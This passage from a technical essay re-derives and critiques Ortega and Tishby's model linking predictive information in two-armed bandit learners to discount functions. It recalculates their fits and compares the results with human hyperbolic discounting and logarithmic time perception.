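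The fitted rate is too low partly because the single exponential is also fitted to the early turns, which it matches poorly. The predictive information can be calculated without simulation. Let h(z) be the average uncertainty about one arm after z random turns. Before averaging, the uncertainty depends only on the arm's surplus of wins over losses. For an arm with bias 3/4, each turn raises the surplus by one with probability 3/8, lowers it by one with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A surplus of s gives odds of 3^s to 1 in favor of the true bias. Averaging the uncertainty over the possible values of s gives h(z), and for two arms Crutchfield and Marzen's formula becomes I(z) = 2 × [1 + h(2z) − 2h(z)]. With one turn on each side, h(1) is 0.9056 and h(2) is 0.8227, so I(1) is 0.023 bits.

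| Turns in the past, and again in the future | Predictive information in bits (own calculation) | Ortega and Tishby's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| 40 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 60 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The calculated curve is S-shaped. The first turn adds 0.02 bits, but between the fifth and the tenth each turn adds almost 0.09. After that the gains shrink. The slow start comes from comparing a short past with an equally short future: with one turn on each side, half the time the two turns concern different arms and share no information at all. (If the future were endless, the first turn would add the most.)

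A discount function based on the calculated values would therefore begin at about 0.05, rise to about 0.17 by the time the agent has half a bit of predictive information, and then fall towards zero. The fitted line begins at 0.2274 and falls from the start. It describes the values reasonably well from about half a bit onwards, and Kanaya and Han's theorem supports the straight approach to zero at the end. This is enough for a claim about the long run under random play, but the theorem requires independent observations, so it does not cover an agent whose earlier results affect which arm it tries next.

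### The agent with nothing to learn

The informed agent knows that arm *a* has a bias of 1/4 and arm *b* a bias of 3/4. It plays *b* on every turn and wins three times in four on average, the best any policy could achieve on this machine. No outcome changes its predictions, so it needs only one memory state and its predictive information is zero.

The informed agent's reward keeps growing while its subjective time stays at zero, so the growth of reward per bit is infinite. The discount function is the reciprocal of that growth, so Ortega and Tishby give the agent δ = 0, which they call infinite discounting. Michel reprinted this entry, including the zero and the word "Infinite", but wrote in his text that the informed agent does not discount future rewards. As statements about preference, these are opposites. An agent that gives future rewards zero weight would give up any amount of them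 for the smallest reward now, while an agent that doesn't discount gives every reward its full weight, however late it arrives.

Ortega and Tishby's reading follows from their mathematics. If a learning agent had less and less left to learn, the upper limit on its predictive information would shrink towards zero, and its discount function would shrink with it. Michel's reading is inconsistent with the number in the table, although it is closer to the usual picture of a well-informed agent that makes the most of its future.

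The informed agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how much it values future payouts. Pulling *b* is the best choice whether the agent cares only about the next payout or cares equally about every payout it will ever get, because today's pull has no effect on what the arms will pay tomorrow. The review *Measuring Time Preferences* defines time preferences as preferences over intertemporal trade-offs. Experimenters commonly measure them by offering people money earlier or later, and work out a discount function from the rate of return that people require for waiting. The bandit never offers the informed agent such a choice, so the agent has no opportunity to show impatience.

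Suppose the casino did offer a deal in which skipping this turn doubles the payouts of the next ten. Skipping costs the agent 0.75 on average and gains it an extra 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. An informed agent that adds up all its winnings accepts, while one that counts only the next payout refuses. Until the offer, both had the same beliefs and pulled the same arm on every turn, so the derivation gives both of them δ = 0. We therefore can't use the function to predict which of them will take the deal.

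A learning agent faces something like an intertemporal trade-off, since trying the less promising arm may forfeit a payout now and lead to better choices later. But the fitted discount functions come from players that choose at random, regardless of what they have learned or how much they value present and future payouts.

### What the function measures

"Learning curve" is a better name for this quantity. Bialek and colleagues define it as the number of extra bits an agent needs to encode its next observation because it does not yet know the underlying pattern. The finite agent needs 1 bit for its first payout, while an agent that knew the biases would need 0.811, so the finite agent's learning curve starts at 0.189 bits and falls towards zero as it identifies the biases. The informed agent's learning curve is always zero. Bialek and colleagues showed that the learning curve is the derivative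 of the predictive information about an endless future. Ortega and Tishby's discount function is also a derivative of predictive information, but it is taken for a past and a future of equal length and divided by the reward per turn.

So δ measures how much further experience would change the agent's predictions, relative to the reward that comes with that experience. It need not reflect a willingness to give up later reward for sooner reward. It also doesn't measure how much of the reward ahead an agent can exploit, since the informed agent exploits the bandit as fully as possible and still gets a weight of zero.

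Ortega and Tishby's discussion of extreme cases has the same difficulty. They write that the subjective clock spins infinitely fast for an agent with little or no memory, such as the informed agent, and slows until it appears frozen for a perfectly rational agent with unlimited capacity. But in this bandit, a perfectly rational agent that knew the biases would also play *b* every time and have nothing to remember. It would be the informed agent, and its clock can't both spin infinitely fast and appear frozen.

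The finite agent reaches the same point through experience. After a hundred random turns, it has gathered almost all of its 2 bits of information, and the weight on its future rewards is close to zero. If that weight were a preference, the agent would have stopped caring about the future just when it had learned how to win.

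## An agent that learns two unknown probabilities

The finite agent stops learning because it has only four hypotheses. Ortega and Tishby's parametric agent plays the same kind of bandit but considers every pair of biases between 0 and 1. It always has something left to learn, so its predictive information grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Its discount function is exponential in subjective time.

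### Updating the counts

The agent keeps a Beta distribution for each arm, with counts of wins and losses that start at one. Its probability of a win is the win count divided by the sum of both. Ortega and Tishby use the past a1, a0, b1, b1 as their example, in which the agent wins and then loses on arm *a* and wins twice on arm *b*:

| Latest turn | Counts for *a* | Counts for *b* | Chance of a win on *a* | Chance of a win on *b* |
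|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| a0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| b1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The finite agent would make similar predictions after these four turns, 0.50 for *a* and 0.70 for *b*. If *b* then gave a reward ten more times in a row, the parametric agent's estimate would rise to 13/14, or 0.93, while the finite agent's could never exceed 0.75.

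After the win and the loss on *a*, the agent's estimate is back at 0.50, but the standard deviation of its distribution for *a* has fallen from 0.29 to 0.22 because biases near 0 and 1 have become less plausible. Most of the agent's later learning likewise narrows its distributions, while its estimates move less and less.

### One bit for every fourfold increase in data

After n pulls of an arm with bias p, the standard deviation of the agent's estimate is about √(p(1−p)/n). For a bias of 0.5, it is 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.025 after 400. Halving the range of plausible values gives the agent one bit of information, or one more binary digit of the bias. Each fourfold increase in data therefore adds one bit per parameter, which matches the formula (K/2) log₂ N for K parameters.

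Bialek and colleagues derive the formula by calculating how much of the prior remains plausible. If another possible bias q is close to the true bias p, each pull on average multiplies the probability of q relative to p by e^(−D), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, is about (q − p)²/[2p(1−p)]. After N pulls the factor is e^(−ND). So q stays plausible only if ND is no larger than about one, which means it must lie within a distance of p proportional to 1/√N.

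With K parameters, the plausible region shrinks in K directions. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) describes it as a K-dimensional cube of width N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observations. The cube covers a share of the prior proportional to N^(−K/2), and identifying that share takes (K/2) log₂ N bits plus a constant. These are the extra bits an agent needs to encode the observations because it did not know the parameters in advance. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) also attributes this term to not knowing the parameter.

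Crutchfield and Marzen extend the result to a past of M observations and a future of N. The predictive information is then roughly (K/2) log₂[MN/(M+N)]. When the past and future each last z turns, this becomes (K/2) log₂(z/2), which is K/2 bits less than for an endless future.

The derivation depends on several conditions:

- The same parameter values must govern the whole sequence. If an arm's bias drifted, old payouts would gradually lose their value as evidence.
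- The prior must be smooth around the true values and must not exclude them.
- Parameter values that are far apart must lead to different predictions, and no parameter may be redundant. If an arm's bias were the product of two unknown numbers, payouts would reveal only the product, so the two numbers would count as one parameter.
- Once the parameters are known, the past must have only a limited amount left to say about the future.
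- The number of observations must be much larger than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexibly the model class can fit arbitrary data. The sine wave with an unknown frequency has one parameter, but its dimension is infinite, which is why the formula can take so long to apply.

Long-range patterns that remain after the parameters are known can add another logarithmic term. Bialek and colleagues write this term as (K*/2) log₂ N, which makes the total ((K + K*)/2) log₂ N. An observer who measured only the predictive information could not separate the two terms, and so could not tell how many parameters the agent is learning from the decay rate of the derived discount function alone.

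The uniform prior fails one version of these conditions. *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011) states the logarithmic formula for priors limited to parameters with bounded Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values. For a coin with bias p, the Fisher information is 1/[p(1−p)], which becomes infinite at p = 0 and p = 1, and the parametric agent's prior includes both values. An exact calculation of the random player's predictive information shows that the formula still holds.

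### Checking the fit

With a uniform prior, every number of wins from 0 to n is equally likely. A given sequence with h wins therefore has probability 1/[(n+1) × C(n,h)], where C(n,h) is the number of ways to order h wins among n pulls. The entropy of n pulls is log₂(n+1) plus the average of log₂ C(n,h) over all values of h. This gives 1 bit for one pull and log₂ 3 + 1/3, or 1.918 bits, for two. One pull therefore carries 1 + 1 − 1.918 = 0.082 bits of information about the next, the same as one flip of a coin with a uniform prior.

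For longer runs, the calculation is the same for each arm. The last step is to average over the ways a random player can divide its turns between the arms, and add up the two results. Ortega and Tishby fitted the formula

I(z) = 1.5283 × log(1 + 0.0884z)

to their simulated values, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Turns in the past, and again in the future | Predictive information in bits (own calculation) | Ortega and Tishby's fit |
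|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 3.56 | 3.49 |
| 200 | 4.50 | 4.47 |

From ten turns onwards, the fit is within 0.1 bits of the calculated value. It is too high at the start, for the same reason as the finite agent's fit.

The theory also predicts the logarithm's coefficient. With K = 2, (K/2) log₂ z equals log₂ z, or 1.443 ln z (own calculation). The fitted coefficient of 1.5283 is 6% higher, probably because growth had not yet settled into its long-run pattern over the simulated range. Between 100 and 200 turns, the calculated curve gains 0.95 bits, slightly less than the one bit per doubling it approaches in the long run.

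The random player's fitted reward is 0.5001 per turn. The height of the discount function is therefore 1.5283 × 0.0884/0.5001, or 0.2701, and its decay rate is 1/1.5283, or 0.6543:

δ(τ) = 0.2701e^(−0.6543τ).

The fitted decay rate is 0.6543 per bit of subjective time, so each bit multiplies the weight by e^(−0.6543), or 0.52. This is close to the theoretical rate of ln 2, or 0.693, at which the weight halves with each bit (own calculation).

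The longest simulated windows contain only about 4.5 bits, and at that point the fitted weight has fallen to about a twentieth of its initial value. Reaching 10 bits would take about 9,500 turns on each side (own calculation). The claim that the decline stays exponential beyond the simulated range therefore depends on the theory, which here is much stronger evidence than the curve fitting.

### More parameters

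The same calculation works for any finite number of parameters. Since (K/2) log₂ z equals K/(2 ln 2) times the natural logarithm of z, the decay rate per bit is the reciprocal, 2 ln 2/K. The weight halves every K/2 bits (own calculation):

| Parameters K | Decay rate per bit | Weight left after 1 bit | Weight left after 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
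| 10 | 0.139 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Adding parameters slows the decline, but it remains exponential as long as K is finite. An observer with only a few bits of data might still mistake the K = 100 discount function for a constant.

An agent with many parameters also gains more bits from each turn, so its subjective clock runs faster, and the slower decline doesn't make it more patient in any ordinary sense. For any K, doubling the number of turns adds K/2 bits and halves the weight, so in clock time the weight falls as 1/z, a power law.

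More parameters can also delay the start of the exponential decline. A player that chooses at random among ten arms pulls each one a fifth as often as it would with two, so it needs about five times as many turns to learn as much about each arm.

The difference between finite and parametric agents can take even longer to appear. Suppose an agent considers only whole percentages from 0% to 100% for each arm. It has a finite set of 101² pairs, so its predictive information can't exceed 2 log₂ 101, or 13.3 bits (own calculation), and its discount function must eventually reach zero. But distinguishing a bias of 50% from one of 51% takes on the order of ten thousand pulls, so after 200 turns the agent's predictions would still be almost identical to the parametric agent's. The model class determines the asymptotic shape, but two classes that lead to different shapes can be indistinguishable over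 any period likely to be observed.

### What changes under Thompson sampling

The fit, the exact calculation and the table of decay rates all assume random play. Ortega and Tishby report that under Thompson sampling, as with the finite agent, predictive information is higher than the random player's at first and then converges to it. They expected this convergence because Thompson sampling settles on the best arm.

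The early part is easy to confirm with one past turn and one future turn. Thompson sampling plays *a* again with probability 2/3 after a win on *a* and 1/3 after a loss, so the first turn helps to predict the next choice as well as the next payout. Working through the four possible first turns gives 0.12 bits of predictive information, three times the random player's 0.04 (own calculation).

The later part is less certain because Ortega and Tishby approximated the parametric agent's choices. They replaced each Beta distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, and their printed formula for the resulting choice probabilities has two errors, one of which is a reversed sign. After a1, a0, b1, b1, exact Thompson sampling plays *b* with probability 0.8, but the printed formula assigns about that probability to *a*. The reversed sign is presumably a misprint, since their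 Thompson players won more often than their random players.

The formula's other error is that it adds the reciprocals of the two arms' variances instead of the variances themselves. This makes no difference when the agent is equally uncertain about both arms. But suppose *a* has one win and one loss, while *b* has 75 wins in 100 pulls. Exact Thompson sampling would try *a* 16% of the time. The printed formula, with its sign corrected, gives 0.2% (own calculation), because it counts the long record on *b* as knowledge about *a* too. If the simulation used this formula, its Thompson player explored far too little.

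Even with the correct formula, convergence to the random player's curve seems unlikely to last. A random player divides its turns equally forever, so it keeps refining both estimates. Under Thompson sampling, pulls of the worse arm typically grow only logarithmically with the number of turns. After a million turns, the worse arm might have been pulled a few hundred times. The estimate for the better arm still gains half a bit whenever the number of turns doubles, while the estimate for the worse arm barely improves.

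Predictive information should therefore grow at about ½ log₂ z in the long run, as if the agent had one parameter instead of two (own calculation). The agent's past choices also carry some information about its future ones, but the record of a rarely played arm is too short to hold many bits. If this rough argument is right, the Thompson player's curve eventually falls below the random player's, so the random player's curve can't be a lower bound. The discount function would still be exponential in subjective time, but it would fall by a factor of four with each bit instead of a factor of two.

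## An agent with no limit on its number of parameters

The parametric agent discounts exponentially because it has a fixed number of parameters to learn. Ortega and Tishby's fourth agent, which they call nonparametric, has infinitely many. They fitted a power law to its predictive information and used it to derive a power-law discount function, which they call hyperbolic. But the power law can't hold in the long run, because the agent encounters new parameters too slowly.

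### A row of bandits

The nonparametric agent assumes it is playing an endless row of two-armed bandits. It starts at bandit 1, moves one bandit forward after each win, and returns to bandit 1 after any loss. Each bandit has its own pair of unknown biases with uniform priors, and the agent keeps separate counts for each. In effect, it believes the odds depend on the length of its current winning streak, since it faces bandit 4 after three wins in a row.

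The past a1, a0, b1, b1 now leads to different predictions. The counts are again wins and losses, starting from one:

| Turn | Bandit played | Updated counts | Next bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 2, 1 for arm *a* | 2 |
| a0 | 2 | 1, 2 for arm *a* | 1 |
| b1 | 1 | 2, 1 for arm *b* | 2 |
| b1 | 2 | 2, 1 for arm *b* | 3 |

The agent has never played bandit 3, so it gives each arm a 0.50 probability of winning. The parametric agent treats all four turns as evidence about the same machine, so it gives arm *b* a 0.75 probability of winning.

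A random player in this simulation wins 0.4721 of its turns, slightly less than half, because every loss sends it back to bandit 1, where it spends more turns when that bandit's arms rarely win. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the average bias of each bandit's two arms. In the long run, the player spends a share 1/(1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + …) of its turns at bandit 1. It also loses that share of its turns, because only a loss leads there. Averaged over the priors, the share is about 0.53, which leaves a win rate of about 0.47 (own calculation).

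### The fitted power law

Ortega and Tishby fitted the random player's predictive information with

I(z) = 0.3291z^0.6327.

Dividing the slope of this curve by the reward per turn gives a weight of 0.441z^(−0.3673). Writing z in terms of τ then gives

δ(τ) = 0.2314τ^(−0.5805).

This weight falls by a third each time subjective time doubles. Between 1 bit and 10 bits of subjective time, it falls to 26% of its initial value, while the parametric agent's weight falls to 0.3%.

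The fit is worse than the other two, with a mean squared error of 0.0779, compared with 0.0018 for the finite agent and 0.0036 for the parametric agent. This is only a weak sign of a problem, because the nonparametric curve also climbs higher, to about 9.4 bits at 200 turns, and its typical error is 0.28 bits. Some of the misfit may come from noise in the simulated averages used to estimate the code length without the past. Taking the logarithm of these noisy averages tends to overstate that code length, and the problem gets worse as predictive information grows.

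A more serious problem is that they didn't compare the power law with any other formula. They plotted the curve on a logarithmic scale and saw that it grew faster than a logarithm, but many functions that aren't power laws also do that. They based their choice of a power law on work by Bialek and colleagues, whom they credit with showing that models with infinitely many parameters have power-law growth. But Bialek and colleagues gave the learning of smooth functions only as one example of a problem with infinitely many parameters and power-law growth.

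### Learning a smooth density

In that example, an observer learns the distribution of a continuous variable. Suppose raindrops hit a wire of length L, and the observer wants to know how the density of hits, Q, varies along the wire. The observer's prior favours smooth densities but does not assume a formula for them. A length l sets the degree of smoothness, so that over a distance w the logarithm of the density typically changes by about √(w/l).

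The observer can estimate the density in a short stretch by counting the drops there. After N drops, a stretch of width w contains about NQw of them, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(NQw). Widening the stretch reduces this error but blurs more of the real variation in density. The two errors balance when 1/(NQw) = w/l, which gives a width of √(l/(NQ)) (own calculation). Bialek and colleagues say their method effectively divides the data into bins of the same width.

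When the density is close to uniform, about √(NL/l) bins fit along the wire, and each contributes about 0.72 bits of predictive information. If L equals l, a hundred drops give ten bins and about 7 bits, while ten thousand give a hundred bins and about 72 bits. Predictive information therefore grows as the square root of the number of observations.

Bialek and colleagues expect the exponent to depend on how smooth the density is assumed to be. It should be smaller for a smoother density, which leaves less to learn, and larger for a density in more dimensions. They describe these expectations as heuristic because the calculations are difficult.

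Whether predictive information grows as a power law depends on how much of the prior lies close to the truth. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a hypothesis. With K parameters, the share of the prior within a small divergence D of the truth shrinks as D^(K/2). For a smooth density, it shrinks roughly as e^(−B/D), with B a constant, which is faster than any power of D. More generally, suppose it shrinks as e^(−B/D^μ). N observations multiply the relative weight of a hypothesis by e^(−ND), so most of the remaining weight lies where B/D^μ + ND is smallest. This minimum grows as N^(μ/(μ+1)), and so does the predictive information. With μ = 1, the exponent is again 1/2.

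In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek and colleagues conclude that predictability depends on this density of hypotheses near the truth and isn't determined by the number of parameters. So the infinite row of bandits doesn't guarantee power-law growth.

### How far along the row the agent gets

A random player wins half the time on average at a bandit it has never tried, and the biases of different bandits are independent. The mean chance of getting from bandit 1 to bandit N without a loss is therefore 2^(−(N−1)). The agent can start from bandit 1 at most z times in z turns, so its chance of reaching bandit N in those turns is at most z × 2^(−(N−1)).

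For 200 turns, this limit is above 1 for the first eight bandits, so it doesn't restrict the chance of reaching them. It is 0.78 for bandit 9 and 0.39 for bandit 10, and keeps halving after that. The chances add up to at most 8 + 1.56, so the agent reaches at most about 9.6 bandits on average (own calculation). Doubling the number of turns raises this maximum average by only one bandit, so the number of bandits grows like log z.

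The number of bandits still grows like log z with better play. Even a player who knew every bias would win only two times in three on average at each new bandit, because the expected value of the larger of two uniform biases is 2/3. With this win rate, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 bandits in 200 turns.

The agent's memory contains four counts for each bandit it has played and its current place in the row. Each count exceeds its starting value by at most z, so storing it takes at most about log₂ z bits. The number of bandits and the number of bits per bandit are both proportional to log z, so the memory can grow no faster than (log z)². Predictive information can't exceed the size of the memory, because the past affects the agent's predictions only through what the memory contains. Any positive power of z eventually overtakes any multiple of (log z)², so the fitted power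 law can't be the true long-run growth (own calculation).

When the agent plays at random, predictive information does grow at this order. Each bandit in the first half of those the agent reaches gets roughly √z turns or more, so it supplies information proportional to log z.

### Why the power law fits anyway

A rough estimate shows why the fit looks reasonable over 200 turns. Suppose the agent spends half its turns at bandit 1, a quarter at bandit 2, and so on, and gains as much information from each bandit as the parametric agent would from the same number of turns. If the agent plays 2z turns instead of z, bandit 1 gets z turns, bandit 2 gets as many as bandit 1 had before, bandit 3 gets as many as bandit 2 had, and so on. The total information therefore rises by the parametric agent's predictive information at z turns, which is 2.65 bits at 50 turns, 3.56 at 100 and 4.50 at 200.

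| Turns in the past, and again in the future | Estimate in bits (own calculation) | Ortega and Tishby's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 400 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 1,600 | 26.5 | 35.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 130 | about 2,060 |

The estimate ignores differences between the bandits' average biases, so it could easily be off by half a bit or more at 200 turns, but the divergence further down the table is much too large for that error to matter. In the estimate, each doubling of the run adds about one bit more than the previous doubling, while in a power law with this exponent it adds 1.55 times as much. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over two or three doublings, and the simulation ended at 201 turns, long before they separate.

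### How quickly new parameters come into play

Information theorists have studied a similar problem in data compression. A sender has to encode symbols from an infinite alphabet without knowing how often each occurs. The redundancy is the number of extra bits the sender needs because the frequencies are unknown. Bontemps (2008), in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets*, proved that if the frequency of the kth symbol is at most a constant times e^(−αk), the worst-case redundancy grows as (log₂ n)²/(4α log₂ e), where n is the number of symbols sent.

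If the limit halves from one symbol to the next, α is ln 2 and the formula becomes ¼(log₂ n)². Each bandit has two unknown biases, while each symbol has only one unknown frequency, so we double the formula. With z in place of n, this gives ½(log₂ z)², which matches the leading term of the estimate for the row of bandits (own calculation). Bontemps's result is about the worst case and the agent's predictive information is an average, so the match supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

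A formula in *Pattern Coding Meets Censoring* (2016) shows how the different kinds of growth are related. Let ν(t) be the number of symbols whose frequency limit is at least 1/t, which are roughly the symbols the sender can expect to have met by the tth observation. The redundancy then grows approximately as

log₂ e × ∫₁ⁿ ν(t)/(2t) dt.

If ν stays at K, the integral gives (K/2) log₂ n, the growth law for K parameters. If ν grows as log₂ t, the integral gives ¼(log₂ n)². If ν grows as a power of t, the redundancy also grows as a power law. With an infinite alphabet, the redundancy always grows faster than a logarithm, but only in some cases as a power law.

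The same distinction applies to bandits. Suppose the agent instead played bandit N only 1/N² as often as bandit 1. The number of bandits it had met after z turns would then grow as √z, and so would its predictive information. The agent would have the same infinite set of unknown biases as before, but it would meet them quickly enough for power-law growth. The form of the growth therefore depends on how fast new parameters come into play, and having infinitely many is not enough to produce a power law.

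### Between exponential and power law

The corrected growth law leads to a different discount function. Suppose that τ = κ(ln z)², where κ is a constant. Its slope is dτ/dz = 2κ(ln z)/z. Since ln z = √(τ/κ), dividing the slope by the reward per turn r gives

δ(τ) = (2/r) × √(κτ) × e^(−√(τ/κ)).

In the long run, the discount function falls roughly as e^(−c√τ), with c = 1/√κ. For growth of ½(log₂ z)², c is about 0.98 (own calculation). The discount rate falls roughly as 1/√τ, which is slower than under a power law.

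The difference is large outside the simulated range. At 200 turns, the agent has about 10 bits of predictive information. It would need about 200,000 turns to reach 100 bits. The next table shows how much of the weight at 10 bits remains at 100 bits:

| Discount function | Share of the weight remaining (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| Ortega and Tishby's power law, τ^(−0.5805) | 0.26 |
| √τ × e^(−0.98√τ) | 0.004 |
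| Parametric agent's exponential, e^(−0.6543τ) | 3 × 10^(−26) |

So the simulated agent is not a hyperbolic discounter in the long run, even in Ortega and Tishby's broad sense of the term. They are still right, more generally, that an agent whose predictive information grew as a power law would have a power-law discount function in subjective time. An agent learning a smooth density would be an example.

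### The suggestion about human memory

Because experiments have found that humans discount hyperbolically, Ortega and Tishby suggest that human judgements about present and future rewards may arise from a rate of memory formation comparable to that of nonparametric models.

Their simulation provides little support for this, because the simulated agent doesn't have the growth they attribute to it. The smooth density models the suggestion better. It grows as z^(1/2), which gives a discount function with an exponent of one, like the strict hyperbola's at long delays. However, people in these experiments choose between calendar delays, while δ(τ) is a function of bits, and the two discount functions no longer match once bits are converted to clock time.

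The best evidence on whether people learn from data with power-law growth comes from language. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found signs of a component of the entropy that grows as the square root of the text's length. Bialek and colleagues regard this as a clear hint that people can use models that no finite set of parameters describes. But Shannon's readers saw at most about a hundred letters, which is a short range for identifying a growth law.

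Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) later studied longer texts in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They used language models to encode a passage with and without the equally long passage before it. The bits saved are an estimate of the predictive information. They found that the benefit of more distant text followed the same pattern at every length they measured, apart from a change of scale, and showed that this pattern implies power-law growth. They cite earlier estimates of the exponent, between about 0.57 and 0.76, from texts of up to a few thousand characters. They caution that the bits their models save need not equal the true mutual information.

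These studies measure how much predictive information a text offers a reader who can use all of it, but a human reader may retain far less. Bialek and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the brain learns as efficiently as the data allow, so the predictive information in language is only an upper limit on what people learn from it.

They also use anatomy to suggest that it may be more useful to treat the brain as a nonparametric learner, although its number of parameters is finite. A region of cortex involved in recognising objects has about five billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A person who moves their eyes three times a second gets at most about a billion glances in ten waking years. If each synapse is a parameter and each glance is an example, the region has more parameters than examples to learn from.

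This would make power-law growth plausible over a human lifetime, but the growth couldn't continue forever. A finite brain can store only a finite number of bits, so its predictive information must eventually level off. By Ortega and Tishby's classification, its discount function would then fall to zero at a finite subjective time, as the finite agent's does. Their suggestion could therefore explain the shape of human discounting over a limited range at most.

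## The same discount curves measured in clock time

Ortega and Tishby measure delay in bits, while experiments on people measure it in days or months. Counting delay in turns changes the shape of each discount function and undermines their suggestion about human memory. In clock time, the agent that discounts hyperbolically is the parametric one, which has two unknown biases to learn, rather than the nonparametric one, which has infinitely many.

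### From bits to turns

The conversion requires no new data and changes only the unit of delay, not the weight on each reward. In Ortega and Tishby's model, τ = I(z), so a reward z turns away has weight δ(I(z)) = I′(z)/r, where r is again the reward per turn.

For the parametric agent, τ = 1.5283 log(1 + 0.0884z) and the discount function is 0.2701e^(−0.6543τ). The decay rate 0.6543 is the reciprocal of 1.5283, so the two constants cancel in the exponent:

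0.2701 × e^(−log(1 + 0.0884z)) = 0.2701/(1 + 0.0884z).

This is the strict hyperbola 1/(1+kt), multiplied by a constant. After 100 turns the agent has 3.49 bits, and both formulas give a weight of 0.027. The same substitution works for the other two learning agents:

| Agent | Weight after τ bits | Weight after z turns (own calculation) | At 10 turns | At 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 0.2274 − 0.1131τ, a straight line | 0.2274e^(−0.0567z), exponential | 0.129 | 0.0008 |
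| Parametric | 0.2701e^(−0.6543τ), exponential | 0.2701/(1 + 0.0884z), hyperbolic | 0.143 | 0.027 |
| Nonparametric | 0.2314τ^(−0.5805), power law | 0.441z^(−0.367), slower power law | 0.189 | 0.081 |

In clock time, the finite agent has a constant discount rate of 5.7% per turn. The parametric agent's rate starts at 8.8% and falls to 0.9% by the hundredth turn, when the nonparametric agent's rate is under 0.4%. Both of these agents are hyperbolic in Ortega and Tishby's broad sense, but only the parametric agent discounts according to the function that psychologists fitted to the choices of people and pigeons.

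The weight ends up proportional to 1/z for any fixed number of parameters, so a hyperbola suggests that the number of parameters is fixed, but we can't work out that number from the hyperbola alone.

The area under the clock-time discount function, multiplied by r, is the predictive information. Suppose the weight falls as z^(−s) at long delays. If s is below one, the area grows as z^(1−s), so predictive information grows as a power law. If s is exactly one, it grows logarithmically. If s is above one, the area is finite and predictive information levels off (own calculation). An agent learning a smooth density, for example, has an s of one half. A strict hyperbola has an s of one, which power-law growth cannot produce, so on this theory it rules out the kind of memory that Ortega and Tishby suggested for people.

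It doesn't rule out the simulated agent. The row of bandits gives long-run growth of about ½(log₂ z)² and a weight that falls as (log z)/z. When the delay doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 turns, this weight falls to 54% of its earlier value, compared with 50% for a hyperbola and 78% for the fitted power law (own calculation). An experimenter would struggle to tell this agent from a hyperbolic discounter.

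### Exponential discounting over logarithmic time

The psychologist Taiki Takahashi had reached almost the same formula without a learning agent. Takahashi (2005), in *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception*, started from the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Doubling a sound's intensity adds about the same amount of loudness whether the sound was faint or strong. Takahashi proposed that future delays work in a similar way, so that a delay t feels like

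T = α log(1 + βt).

Someone who discounts exponentially over this perceived time, at a constant rate k, weights a reward by e^(−kT). In calendar time the weight is 1/(1 + βt)^(kα), so the discount rate falls as t grows, even though k is constant.

An experiment by the economist Richard Thaler shows how this could work. People wanted an extra $15 to wait three months for a $15 lottery prize, and an extra $45 to wait a year (as described in Kim and Zauberman, 2009, *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*). The prize lost half its value in three months and three quarters in a year, so in calendar time the annual discount rate fell from 277% to 139%. But if a year feels only twice as long as three months, the prize halves in value over each equal stretch of perceived time, and the rate is constant. Takahashi's formula gives this ratio if β is 2/3 per month, because log(1 + 8)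 is twice log(1 + 2) (own calculation).

Takahashi's formula produces the simple hyperbola only if kα equals one. The two constants describe different things, a person's impatience and their perception of time, so there is no reason to expect their product to be one. In Ortega and Tishby's model, the decay rate is always the reciprocal of the clock's coefficient, so the parametric agent's exponent must be one and its discount curve in clock time must be the simple hyperbola.

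However, it isn't clear that the human exponent is one. Putting Thaler's two answers into Takahashi's formula gives an exponent of 0.63 (own calculation). By the area argument above, a long-run exponent of 0.63 would correspond to predictive information that grows as z^0.37, which would support Ortega and Tishby's suggestion after all. Two average answers can't establish an exponent, and a curve e^(−c√t) passes through both points just as well. But they show that finding "hyperbolic" discounting isn't enough to test the theory, and that the exponent has to be measured at long delays.

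Takahashi pointed out that people addicted to drugs discount more steeply, and that drugs acting on the brain's dopamine system also distort the perception of time. He suggested that such drugs might make perceived time a more curved function of clock time. He had no data of his own, and asked for experiments that measured both discounting and time perception.

### How long the future seems

Zauberman, Kim and colleagues soon ran such experiments, reported in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009). They asked people to mark how long various future periods seemed on a line from "very short" to "very long". Logarithmic and power functions both fitted the answers better than a linear function did. Calculated in calendar time, annual discount rates fell as the delay grew, but over most periods they no longer fell when calculated in each person's perceived time.

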